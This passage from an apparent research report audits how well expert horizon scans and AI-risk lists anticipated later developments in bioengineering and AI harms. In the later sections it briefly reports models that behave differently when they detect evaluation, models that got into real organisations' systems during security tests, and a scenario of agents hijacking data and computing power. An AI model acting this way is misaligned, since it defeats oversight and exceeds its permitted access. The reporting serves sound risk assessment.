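| First medicine based on CRISPR gene editing approved (2023) | Listed, under human genome editing | Too vague, under personalised medicine |
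| Nobel Prize for protein design and AI structure prediction (2024) | Too vague, under automated design tools | Listed, under protein engineering |
| Countries agree how a fund will share profits from digital genetic data (2024) | Listed, under the Nagoya Protocol | Not listed |
| Scientists warn against creating mirror life (2024) | Voted out, as part of xenobiology | Not listed |
| US government restricts funding for risky pathogen experiments (2025) | Not listed | Not listed |
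| **Coverage, clear listings only** | **3 of 10 (30%)** | **2 of 9 (22%)** |
| **Coverage, vague listings included** | **5 of 10 (50%)** | **4 of 9 (44%)** |

Together, the scans clearly listed five of the ten developments, or seven if vague listings count, which is more than either listed alone. Even with vague listings included, each scan's own coverage was well below the 76% achieved by Sweden's drug scanners, who had the advantage of being able to identify every candidate.

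These percentages could easily change. Replacing one development with another could move the 2017 figure by ten percentage points, and some verdicts are debatable. For example, the 2020 issue on crops covered new breeding methods and slow, expensive regulation, but not the possibility that governments might relax the rules. A strict evaluator would count that as a miss.

### What the bioengineering panels got right

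The 2017 panel did best on human genome editing. It wrote that the question of inheritable changes was becoming more relevant and placed the issue in its nearest time band, under five years. In November 2018, a year after publication, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two gene-edited girls. Kemp and colleagues date the announcement to late 2019, which overstates the panel's lead time by a year.

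The best issue the 2020 panel chose was protein engineering. The panel noted that machine learning was getting much better at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, and said a revolution in protein design was possible within five years. It also warned that the same methods could make toxins easier to produce. The panel made its final choices in October 2019, about a year before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 system showed how accurate such predictions could be.

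The same panel was right that pig organs would matter, but expected this to take more than ten years. Surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022, less than two years after the scan appeared. The operation was experimental, so the panel's estimate could still prove right for routine transplants. But a regulator who relied on it might have prepared rules too late for the first trials.

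### Vaccines and vague listings

The 2017 scan included an issue on pandemic platforms, but its examples were standardised influenza vaccines and antibodies grown in plants. It did not mention mRNA, the technique behind the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a viral protein.

Each panel devoted an issue to a specific vaccine technology, and both chose production in plants. A health ministry deciding which method to support would have learned from the scans that flexible platforms were valuable, but the most specific advice pointed to production in plants. The table therefore counts the 2017 entry as vague, even though the general idea was sound.

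### Mirror life and other rejected issues

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror cell would be made of the opposite forms. Sutherland and colleagues explain that such a cell might escape immune systems and existing antimicrobial drugs, although nobody knows whether it could cause disease. Biologists have made some mirror proteins and RNA, but not the full machinery that a cell needs to copy itself. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life without strong evidence that it would be safe.

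*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, published in 2017, does not mention mirror life by name, but it gives xenobiology, the study of life with unnatural chemistry, as an example of a subject the panel left out for being too improbable, difficult or distant. Yet the panel had been asked to consider effects up to 20 years ahead, and the public warning about mirror life came seven years after the paper. The organisers concede in the paper that such subjects can make good horizon issues "precisely for the reasons we excluded them", and suggest a separate process for them.

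Mirror life did reach the 2026 conservation list, about a year after the warning. Like artificial superintelligence ten years earlier, it was new to many conservationists, but specialists were already debating it. It is an odd case for an audit because the development was a warning about something that does not yet exist. Without it, clear coverage would be 33% for the 2017 scan and 25% for the 2020 scan.

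The 2017 panel also put the problem of applying old European rules on genetically modified organisms to newer products on its long list, but not among its final 20 issues. Governments have since begun to rewrite such rules, so the panel fairly clearly rejected a good issue.

The 2017 panel scored brain-machine interfaces highly enough for the top 20, but then decided that they were not biological engineering and voted to replace them. The 2020 scan used a broader definition and listed electronic probes that mimic nerve cells. The table of ten developments leaves out brain implants because it would be unfair to count them against the 2017 panel.

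### How far the novelty rule explains the omissions

The 2017 scan was looking for issues that were little known outside bioengineering. But its organisers say they may have omitted some, such as extreme risks from small groups with malicious intent, because people in the field already discussed them widely. Omitting issues for that reason can remove ones that the intended readers need, since a health minister may not know about a danger that every bioengineer knows about.

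Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the omissions in 2020, because well-known issues could evidently still make the final list. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on it, well above the 55% threshold the conservation scan now uses to flag issues that may not be novel.

Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, are a puzzling omission. The 2017 organisers sent participants an example of a suitably specific issue, which was about the changing regulation of these experiments, but no such issue reached the final list. The subject became far more prominent after 2020, when people began to argue about whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory.

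Some good issues may also have been lost before anyone discussed them. In 2020, the first round of scoring roughly halved the long list, and only the 41 highest-ranked issues went to the workshop. After discussion there, 11 issues that had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round made the final 20, including four of the final top five. The issues cut before the workshop had no chance to rise in this way. The published score sheets would show whether those issues included any of the developments missing from the 2020 list.

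## Where bias enters and which steps reduce it

### Who the organisers ask

A scan can lose a good issue before scoring begins because nobody the panel consulted had heard of it. Sutherland and colleagues report consulting roughly 700 people for the 2026 conservation scan, more than 10% of them outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Two years earlier, the panel had consulted over 1,700 people, about 20% of them in the Global South. The definitions differ slightly, but the number of people consulted in poorer countries may have fallen from about 340 to under 100. The panel is also less international than the scan's global scope suggests, since 19 of the 2026 paper's 26 authors give a British address.

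Recruiting from more countries probably changes which issues a panel lists, but the evidence is weak. The 2017 bioengineering panel came only from Britain and the United States. For the 2020 scan, Kemp and colleagues recruited 38 people from six continents, and the two lists differed substantially. But half the panel was new, the definition of bioengineering had become broader and the science had advanced, so nobody can say how much the wider geography contributed. The panel also lost its members from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia before the final vote, because thirteen people could not attend the workshop.

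Organisers often choose experts by reputation, which can be a poor guide to judgement. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested a method related to Delphi in which people investigate a question, estimate privately, discuss it and estimate again. They asked 76 people 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers could be checked against monitoring data within months. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the men who took part were slightly less accurate than the women and more overconfident. Participants gave ranges that should have contained the right answer 80% of the time. The men's ranges did so 61% of the time and the women's 81%, partly because the women gave wider ranges.

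That study doesn't show that expertise is useless, because everyone in it knew something about the subject. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) in which panels became more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on others. They recommend panels whose members know different parts of the subject.

### Familiar topics and broad titles

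Panel members tend to submit topics that are important but already well known. Wintle and colleagues write that, in their experience, avoiding this takes strong chairing and a group that accepts the exercise's aim. The familiarity filter helps, but it removes a well-known topic only after somebody has submitted it in place of a more obscure one.

As a remedy at the submission stage, Kemp and colleagues asked two members, without telling the others, to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. The pair proposed nine; six reached the workshop and four made the final list of 20. That is a large share for two people out of 38, but nine issues picked at random from the long list of 83 would put at least four on the final list about one time in seven.

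The devil's advocates' issues were also only slightly less familiar than the rest. On average, 68% of participants had heard of them, compared with 70% for issues overall. Kemp and colleagues get a lower figure of 61% by leaving out the pair's two best-known issues, but a fair comparison would also leave out the other members' best-known issues.

A 1940 survey that Rowe and Wright cite helps explain why broad issues outscore narrow ones. In it, 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% still did when the question specified letting radicals hold meetings. A panel member can similarly agree that a broad subject is important without thinking of any particular development.

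To counter this, the organisers of the 2017 bioengineering scan wrote a gain-of-function example at five levels of detail and asked participants to aim for the middle one. Level 1, research that people could use for good or harm, was too broad, and level 5, a single symposium on pausing gain-of-function experiments, was too narrow. The guide did not fully work, since the final list still included "Human genome editing" and "Shifting ownership models in biotechnology".

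Discussion can catch some wording problems that the organisers miss. The agencies that collect the reef data reviewed Hemming and colleagues' 14 questions beforehand, but two were still ambiguous. On another question, one participant first estimated that divers would see 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, then corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. The answer was 0.14. The researchers attribute most of the very large improvements on that question to clarifying what it meant.

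### Scoring a long list

Giving members the long list in three different orders spreads the effect of fatigue across the issues, but it doesn't improve a tired member's judgement. The organisers could measure the effect with data they already collect, by comparing the ranks an issue received from members who saw it early and members who saw it late.

Combining novelty and impact in one score creates a different problem. Two members who agree completely about an issue can still score it differently if one cares mostly about novelty and the other about impact. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for separate scores, but decided that this would burden participants and add little. That objection is reasonable for a long list of 83 issues, but less convincing for the 41 that reached the workshop, where participants discussed each issue for about ten minutes before scoring it.

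They also decided against asking participants how uncertain they were, because experts are poor at judging this. The reef study suggests that experts can judge their uncertainty better when asked the right questions. Hemming and colleagues asked participants for their lowest, highest and best estimates, then how confident they were that the range contained the truth. After discussion, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the right answer 77% of the time.

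### Persuasion in the workshop

Anonymous scoring means nobody has to vote with a senior colleague or the majority. In Marist Circle's *Researchers Identify Top Biological Conservation Issues of 2024*, Sutherland says that one person with strong views cannot have much influence: "They've got to convince other people that they're right." But a confident speaker with weak evidence may also convince them. Rowe and Wright warn that discussion may give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent members.

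Their own 1996 experiment suggests that panel members should hear each other's reasons between rounds. Before answering again, some participants saw the group's average estimates, some saw other people's reasons, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The larger changes in the other two groups did not tend to improve accuracy. This supports the conservation scan's practice of discussing the evidence for each issue and keeping the new rankings hidden until the end of the day.

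Kemp and colleagues take the large changes in ranking at the 2020 workshop as a sign that deliberation was effective. The changes show that discussion altered people's views, but only a later look-back could show whether it improved the list.

### What an average hides

Suppose three panel members rank four issues, with 1 as the best:

| Issue | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
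| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Issues C and D have the same average, although every member thought C was weak and one member ranked D second. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell which issue the members disagreed about.

Kendall's W measures how far a panel agrees across the whole list:

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of members and n is the number of issues. S measures how far apart the issues' totals are, and is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. The average total in the table is 7.5, so S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 = 27, and W = (12 × 27) ÷ (9 × 60) = 0.6. W would be 1 if all three members had ranked the issues identically, and 0 if their disagreements had cancelled out and left every issue with the same total.

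Members who rank at random still agree slightly by chance, so their W averages 1 ÷ m, where m is the number of members. That average is 0.33 for three members, so a W of 0.6 is weaker evidence of real agreement than it seems.

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* gives a W of 0.150 for the first round of the 2017 scan. The analysis compared 210 pairs of participants, which implies 21 sets of scores and a chance level of about 0.05. The participants therefore agreed only slightly more than chance would explain. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.112, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The organisers call the agreement "substantial", which overstates it. It was statistically significant, but that only means chance is unlikely to explain it.

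A panel's average can still be fairly stable when its members disagree, because their individual preferences partly cancel out. With agreement this low, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.7 between the average scores of two similar panels of 21 people, and below 0.5 for panels of seven. A panel of 21 can therefore separate strong issues from weak ones, but whether an issue ranks 20th or 25th depends heavily on who is on the panel.

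W measures agreement across the whole list, so it doesn't show which issues divided the panel. Organisers could show this by publishing the spread of ranks for each issue.

### Do Delphi and IDEA beat ordinary meetings?

Rowe and Wright counted the experiments that compared the accuracy of Delphi groups with that of other groups:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi did better | Delphi did worse | No clear difference |
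|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meetings | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Averages of people who did not interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |

One further comparison with meetings had mixed results, with Delphi better on factual questions and worse on forecasts.

Counting studies shows how often Delphi won but not by how much, and Rowe and Wright concede that the differences are not always large. Seven of the 12 wins over simple averages came with qualifications, such as an improvement that was not statistically significant. Many of the experiments also asked students general-knowledge questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

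In one of the qualified wins, extra rounds made a Delphi panel better at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would happen. That result is less encouraging for horizon scans, which don't predict dates.

The IDEA test on the Great Barrier Reef provides actual effect sizes. Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned participants to eight groups and scored 13 of the 14 questions, since a change in how officials collected data had spoiled the other one. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is a perfect set of answers:

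| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Groups | 0.032 | 0.027 |

Averaging alone cut the typical error by about 24%, discussion alone by about 17%, and the two together by 36%. After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Nobody could have picked out the best individuals in advance, so a group was the safer choice.

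The evidence for averaging is stronger than the evidence for discussion. The study had no control group that simply answered twice, so some of the later improvement may have come from thinking again. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

On the reef questions, combining the answers of all 58 people who completed both rounds worked no better than combining those of five to nine people. A horizon scan may still need more than seven members, because the reef questions had factual answers, and a panel whose members agree as little as the 2017 panel's did needs more people to produce a stable ranking. A larger panel also suggests more issues to consider.

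Kemp and colleagues write in one passage that structured methods such as IDEA outperform prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. Elsewhere in the paper, citing the same source, they say only that IDEA "performed well relative to" such markets in early studies, a weaker claim that is safer to rely on.

### False authority

Critics of Delphi argue that its rounds and statistics make opinion look like measurement, so readers trust the result too much. Horizon scans are open to the same criticism, because readers see 15 or 20 issues chosen by experts through a careful procedure. They have no reason to suspect that two of those experts, picked at random, might barely agree.

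The organisers of the 2017 bioengineering scan reply that they only want to structure judgements about complex futures for which no neat data exist. They accept that trend analysis will probably forecast precisely defined events better if past data are available. They also point out that Delphi has done better than traditional meetings, and they believe its benefits carry over to broader work on the future.

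This is a good reason to prefer the method to an ordinary meeting. It doesn't answer the complaint about undue trust, because the method can be better than a meeting and still deserve less confidence than readers give it. It is also an assumption that the benefits carry over to scans, since the experiments used questions with right answers and a scan's question has none when the panel votes. Neither bioengineering scan ranked its final 20 issues, which avoids some false precision.

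### Issues written by language models

Wintle and colleagues expect AI to allow searches free of the human searcher's biases. AI-written issues have come up twice in the conservation scans, both times briefly, and none reached the final 15.

The scan for 2024 included a trial of AI-generated topics. An AI specialist used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to generate 20 topics, and revised the instructions when the models produced irrelevant topics or seemed biased towards certain subjects. Two organisers then chose five of the topics for the long list of 96. Until voting ended, only the four people involved knew that any topics had come from AI. One of the five reached the workshop, where it ranked 24th.

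This is weak evidence about whether AI can find good issues. Five issues picked at random from the 96 would all miss the final 15 about 40% of the time. People also strongly influenced the result by steering the models and rejecting 15 of the 20 topics. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

The two AI-assisted issues in the 2026 scan were not a planned test and faced extra scrutiny. Even without that scrutiny, two randomly chosen issues would both miss the final list about 69% of the time. Other contributors may also have used AI without anyone noticing, in which case some AI-assisted issues could have done better than the official result suggests.

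In both years, the only measure of success was the panel's vote, which is subject to all the biases above. An AI-written issue that the panel rejected could still turn out to matter. If the organisers have kept the five AI-written issues from the 2024 scan, an evaluator could check them in about 2033, alongside the issues that people proposed.

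## How earlier expert lists of AI risks have held up

Some expert lists of AI dangers are now old enough to check against events, including a 2018 report on malicious use, a 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes and a group of papers that the British government wrote in 2023. These three had no novelty test, so they aren't horizon scans in the strict sense, but they address much the same question as a scan of AI risk would.

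In the tables below, an item has materialised if well-documented real cases fit its description, and partly materialised if the real cases are narrower than the description. An item marked "no clear evidence" may still have happened, because criminals and spies hide their methods. Many items are loosely worded, and a second judge would probably reach different verdicts on several.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

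In February 2017, three research centres at Oxford and Cambridge held a two-day workshop for experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported the results. The workshop had 36 named participants, and the report had 26 authors. Participants discussed possible attacks and defences, and a smaller group voted on which defences deserved more research, but nobody scored the threats.

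The report covered only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It gave 19 examples of threats and warned that some might never happen.

| Domain | Materialised | Partly materialised | No clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital (8) | Automated, personalised scams; finding software flaws; more automated hacking; automating criminals' routine tasks | Choosing victims by their wealth; attacking AI systems; copying a private model | Floods of human-like web traffic |
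| Physical (5) | None | None | Terrorist use of commercial AI systems; high-skill attacks by low-skill people; larger attacks by small groups; swarms; attacks distant in time and place |
| Political (6) | State surveillance of dissent; fake recordings of leaders | Drowning out real information; manipulating what people see online | Personalised disinformation; finding influential people to target |

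Six of the 19 threats (32%) materialised, or 11 (58%) counting partial cases. The digital threats did much better than the physical ones.

They were also real forecasts, because in 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at a security conference expected one within a year. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals now use AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled people. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to extort at least 17 organisations. The model helped to steal data, analysed victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the ransom notes.

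Some of the partial verdicts are generous. For example, the 2018 report predicted that attackers would work out a private model's internal parameters by sending it queries. The UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) describes a milder case, in which researchers trained another model, Alpaca, on GPT-3.5's answers. This copied some of GPT-3.5's abilities but not its parameters.

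The verdicts on the physical threats depend on whether military use counts. Armies now use drones that can guide themselves to a target, so an evaluator who included them would move at least one of the five threats to "partly". But the report focused mainly on terrorists and other small groups, and the Islamic State was already attacking with human-piloted drones when the report came out.

Two of the six successes needed little foresight. Some governments were already using technology to watch dissidents, and face-swapped videos had appeared in late 2017. The four digital successes were more impressive, but the clearest cases date from 2024 and 2025, more than five years after the report. This delay doesn't make the forecasts wrong, because the five-year limit applied to the technology, not to its use in crime.

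### The 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes

University College London held a workshop in February 2019 at which 31 people rated crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten came from police, defence and other public bodies, and seven came from companies. An act could count as a crime even if it was not yet illegal (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020, *AI-enabled future crime*).

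Small teams wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid of 16 spaces. The grid's seven columns had room for one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes, so a team could put only a few crimes at the extremes. The teams filled in four grids, for harm, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers turned the columns into scores from −3 to +3, averaged them across teams and put the four qualities on a common scale. They then combined them:

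concern = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

A crime therefore had to be both feasible and serious to rank high. For example, if the first sum is 1.5 and the second is −0.5, the crime scores −0.5, even if it is easy to commit.

The paper puts the number of crimes rated at 18 but describes 20. UCL's announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), also gives 20, and the table covers all of them.

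| Crime | Concern | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked audio or video of a person | High | Materialised | $25 million fraud in Hong Kong, 2024 |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No clear evidence | |
| Tailored phishing | High | Materialised | Scammers use AI to personalise messages |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | No clear evidence | |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Partly | The 17 organisations extorted with Claude |
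| AI-written fake news | High | Materialised | Over 1,000 AI-written news sites by 2025 |
| Criminals obtaining military robots | Medium | No clear evidence | |
| Selling fake AI ("snake oil") | Medium | Materialised | US fraud charges over a shopping app, 2025 |
| Poisoning training data | Medium | No clear evidence | |
| Cyberattacks that use machine learning | Medium | Materialised | Spying on about 30 targets with Claude, 2025 |
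| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | No clear evidence | |
| Locking people out of online life | Medium | No clear evidence | |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Materialised | Face swaps on stolen identity cards, Hong Kong |
| Crashing financial markets | Medium | No clear evidence | |
| Exploiting biased algorithms | Low | Materialised | Already widespread in 2020 |
| Burglar robots | Low | No clear evidence | |
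| Evading AI detection | Low | Partly | Malware that changes to avoid antivirus software |
| AI-written fake reviews | Low | Materialised | US regulators banned them in 2024 |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Partly | US conviction involving chatbots, 2025 |
| Forged art or music | Low | Partly | Royalty fraud with AI-made songs |

The panel's first choice, impersonation, was a good one. In the Hong Kong case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred the money after a video call in which all the other participants were fake. The 2018 report had also described a hypothetical chatbot that could pass as another person on a video call.

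The rest of the ranking was a poor guide to which crimes would occur:

| Concern | Crimes | Materialised | Partly | No clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 3 (50%) | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 8 | 3 (38%) | 0 | 5 |
| Low | 6 | 2 (33%) | 3 | 1 |

Three of the six high-concern crimes materialised, compared with two of the six low-concern ones. But six crimes picked at random from the 20 would have about a 46% chance of including at least three that materialised. If partial cases are counted, the low-concern group had the highest rate, at five out of six.

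The panel is only partly to blame for this. It ranked crimes by how concerning they were, not how likely they were, and it put some low because it thought they would do little damage. Caldwell and colleagues wrote that people were already exploiting biased algorithms. The 15 years also run until 2034, so crimes using driverless vehicles, and the others without clear evidence, could still happen.

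Whether a crime relied on vehicles, drones or robots was a better predictor of whether it would materialise than its rank was. There is no clear evidence of any of the four crimes that relied on them, while 12 of the other 16 have at least partly materialised. Caldwell and colleagues noted that AI is better suited to bank fraud than to a pub brawl, but driverless vehicles were still in the high-concern group.

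The panel ranked forgery last, partly because it doubted that AI could produce a physical painting good enough to fool a gallery. Music needs no physical object, though, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by using automated accounts to play AI-generated songs. The case only partly fits the description of forgery, because the fraud relied more on fake listeners than on a false claim about who wrote the songs.

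### The British government's papers of 2023

The British government prepared three papers for the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Eight outside reviewers commented on the main discussion paper without endorsing it. A second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, drew on more than 50 experts and included five scenarios for 2030. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.

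The third, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is the easiest to score. It combined research, intelligence assessments and expert advice, and it included a scale defining its terms as probabilities. For instance, "unlikely" meant 25–35% and "highly likely" meant 80–90%.

| Possible development by 2025 | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
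| AI lets less skilled attackers do things they could not do before | 95–100% | Happened |
| Criminals' use of AI speeds up scams, voice cloning, child abuse images and similar crimes | 80–90% | Happened |
| AI progress slows | 25–35% | Did not happen |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | 25–35% | Did not happen, but came close |
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | Did not happen |

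All five of the paper's forecasts were in the right direction, but five are too few to check calibration, and some were easy. Criminals were already using AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted, as the main discussion paper noted at the time. The forecasts also covered a short period, "the next 18 months".

Whether the hacking forecast has held up depends on the word "fully". In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a spying group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. A reader who took "unlikely" to mean the danger was remote would have been badly prepared.

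The paper also predicted that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. They did, but such a forecast could hardly be wrong, and it doesn't indicate what to prepare for.

The paper also ranked digital threats first among its three broad groups of risk. It predicted that political threats would become as significant by 2025 and that physical threats would rise as AI spread into more machines. Digital crime has indeed produced the clearest harm, and physical attacks the least. The evidence on political threats is less settled. In January 2024 an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged voters in New Hampshire to stay at home, but it is hard to show that fakes have changed the result of an election.

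### Scenarios that arrived early

The five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* are harder to assess because they were not presented as predictions. The report explains that they deliberately leave out benign futures. They were also developed quickly, in time for the summit. An evaluator can still check which parts have come true.

In one scenario, set close to 2030, a model might hide its behaviour because it recognised that people were evaluating it. According to AAP's release, some models could already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly by early 2026. The 2023 paper had listed this ability as one that could make an existential threat more likely, so the warning was specific and came more than two years ahead.

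The scenario called "AI disappoints" has fared worst. In it, AI still struggled with multi-step tasks in 2030 and usually needed close supervision. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. That length, measured by how long the tasks would take a person, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI could still disappoint investors, but the scenario's description of what it can do is already out of date.

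*AI Scenarios 2030* revises the 2023 set and is the closest thing to an official review of these papers. It explains how AI, investment and international politics had changed, and it treats AI's effect on jobs separately from how much people use AI. Its opening chapters do not assess the old scenarios against what happened. However, the new slow scenario assumes much more capable AI than the old one did, which implies that the old one had failed.

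The new scenarios will be just as hard to score. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities and expects the real future to contain elements of every scenario, so almost no outcome could prove the set wrong. The scenarios can still help officials to test a policy.

### Recent harms that the lists had or lacked

Measuring the lists' coverage requires an outside record of recent harms. The best single source is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report is independent of the 2018 and 2020 exercises but less independent of the British papers, because the nations at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed the main discussion paper.

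The first six harms in the table come from press coverage and summaries of that review. The last two come from lawsuits and AI companies' disclosures in 2026. A different choice of harms would change the totals.

| Harm in 2025–26 | 2018 report | 2020 ranking | British papers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice or face | Listed | Listed, ranked first | Listed |
| Criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
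| Sexual images of adults without consent | Mentioned in passing | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI-made child abuse images | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Out of scope | Out of scope | Too vague |
| Models that behave differently in tests | Out of scope | Out of scope | Listed |
| Chatbots alleged to encourage delusions and suicide | Out of scope | Out of scope | Too vague |
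| Models entering real systems during tests | Out of scope | Out of scope | Partly listed |

The British papers clearly listed four of the eight harms. The 2018 report and the 2020 workshop listed two each, mostly because their scope was narrower. The report excluded unintended harm, and the workshop looked only for crimes. Of the four harms within the scope of all three exercises, the report and the workshop each listed two.

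### Sexual images

The most serious risk that the earlier lists missed was sexual images of real people made without their consent. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*, personalised deepfake pornography disproportionately affects women and girls.

The experts did not need unusual foresight to see that deepfakes would mainly be used to make pornography without consent. The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues described how face-swapped pornography had spread on Reddit in late 2017, but treated it as an early sign that people would stop trusting video and did not discuss the harm to the people shown. The UCL ranking put deepfakes first but left out this use. In September 2019, after the UCL workshop but almost a year before the ranking appeared, the company Deeptrace had estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online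 were pornography made without consent.

The way the UCL workshop judged harm may explain the omission. Caldwell and colleagues noted that the panel tended to rate severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many. It put AI-assisted stalking in the low-concern group because stalkers target individuals, which seemed to rule out large-scale crime. But a cheap tool can cause widespread harm if thousands of people each use it against one victim. A panel of security and technology specialists may also have been less likely to raise the subject than people who work with victims of sexual abuse.

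The British papers named child abuse images and "sextortion", in which criminals threaten to release sexual images of a victim. They did not list sexual images of adults as a separate risk.

### Chatbots and vulnerable people

The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) reports evidence that some users develop a "pathological" emotional dependence on chatbots. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its users show heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

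In October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that eight US state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The courts have not ruled on the claims, so the table counts the allegations as a major development without assuming they are true.

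The main British paper contained most of the elements of this warning, but it never said that a chatbot might worsen a user's mental illness. Its section on unreliable information said that chatbots tend to agree with their users and that this might lead to harmful behaviour, and it mentioned children and vulnerable people. A separate section, on how AI might manipulate people into giving up control, described a companion chatbot whose user was "happily retired from human relationships".

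A more generous evaluator could count this as a success, because the paper did say that AI had nudged users towards harmful actions. Even then, the warning would not have been very early, because Belgian newspapers had already reported in March 2023 that a man killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had got into real organisations' systems during security tests. That September, Anthropic assessed its own cases and concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

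The British papers came closest to predicting this. The main one said AI systems might one day carry out cyberattacks by themselves. In one of the 2030 scenarios, AI agents pursued their goals regardless of collateral damage and hijacked other people's data and computing power. The scenario set this in the late 2020s, after open-source developers had released the agents to the public. The actual incidents happened earlier, while leading companies were testing their own models, so a regulator who had prepared for the scenario would have been watching the wrong developers at too late a stage.

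All three exercises listed fraud by impersonation, but they did not identify it independently. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the 2018 report, also advised on the British scenarios, and the UCL organisers had read the 2018 report before they published their ranking. Experts who share sources and colleagues are likely to omit the same risks, which may be one reason none of the three exercises listed sexual images of adults as a separate risk.

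## How expert panels' forecasts about AI have resolved

The British government's five probabilities were too few to test its calibration, but other exercises have asked experts for many more. Events have now settled, or "resolved", enough of those forecasts to show which way the experts tended to err.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in one of those subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic about AI than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

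By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organisers, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
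| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

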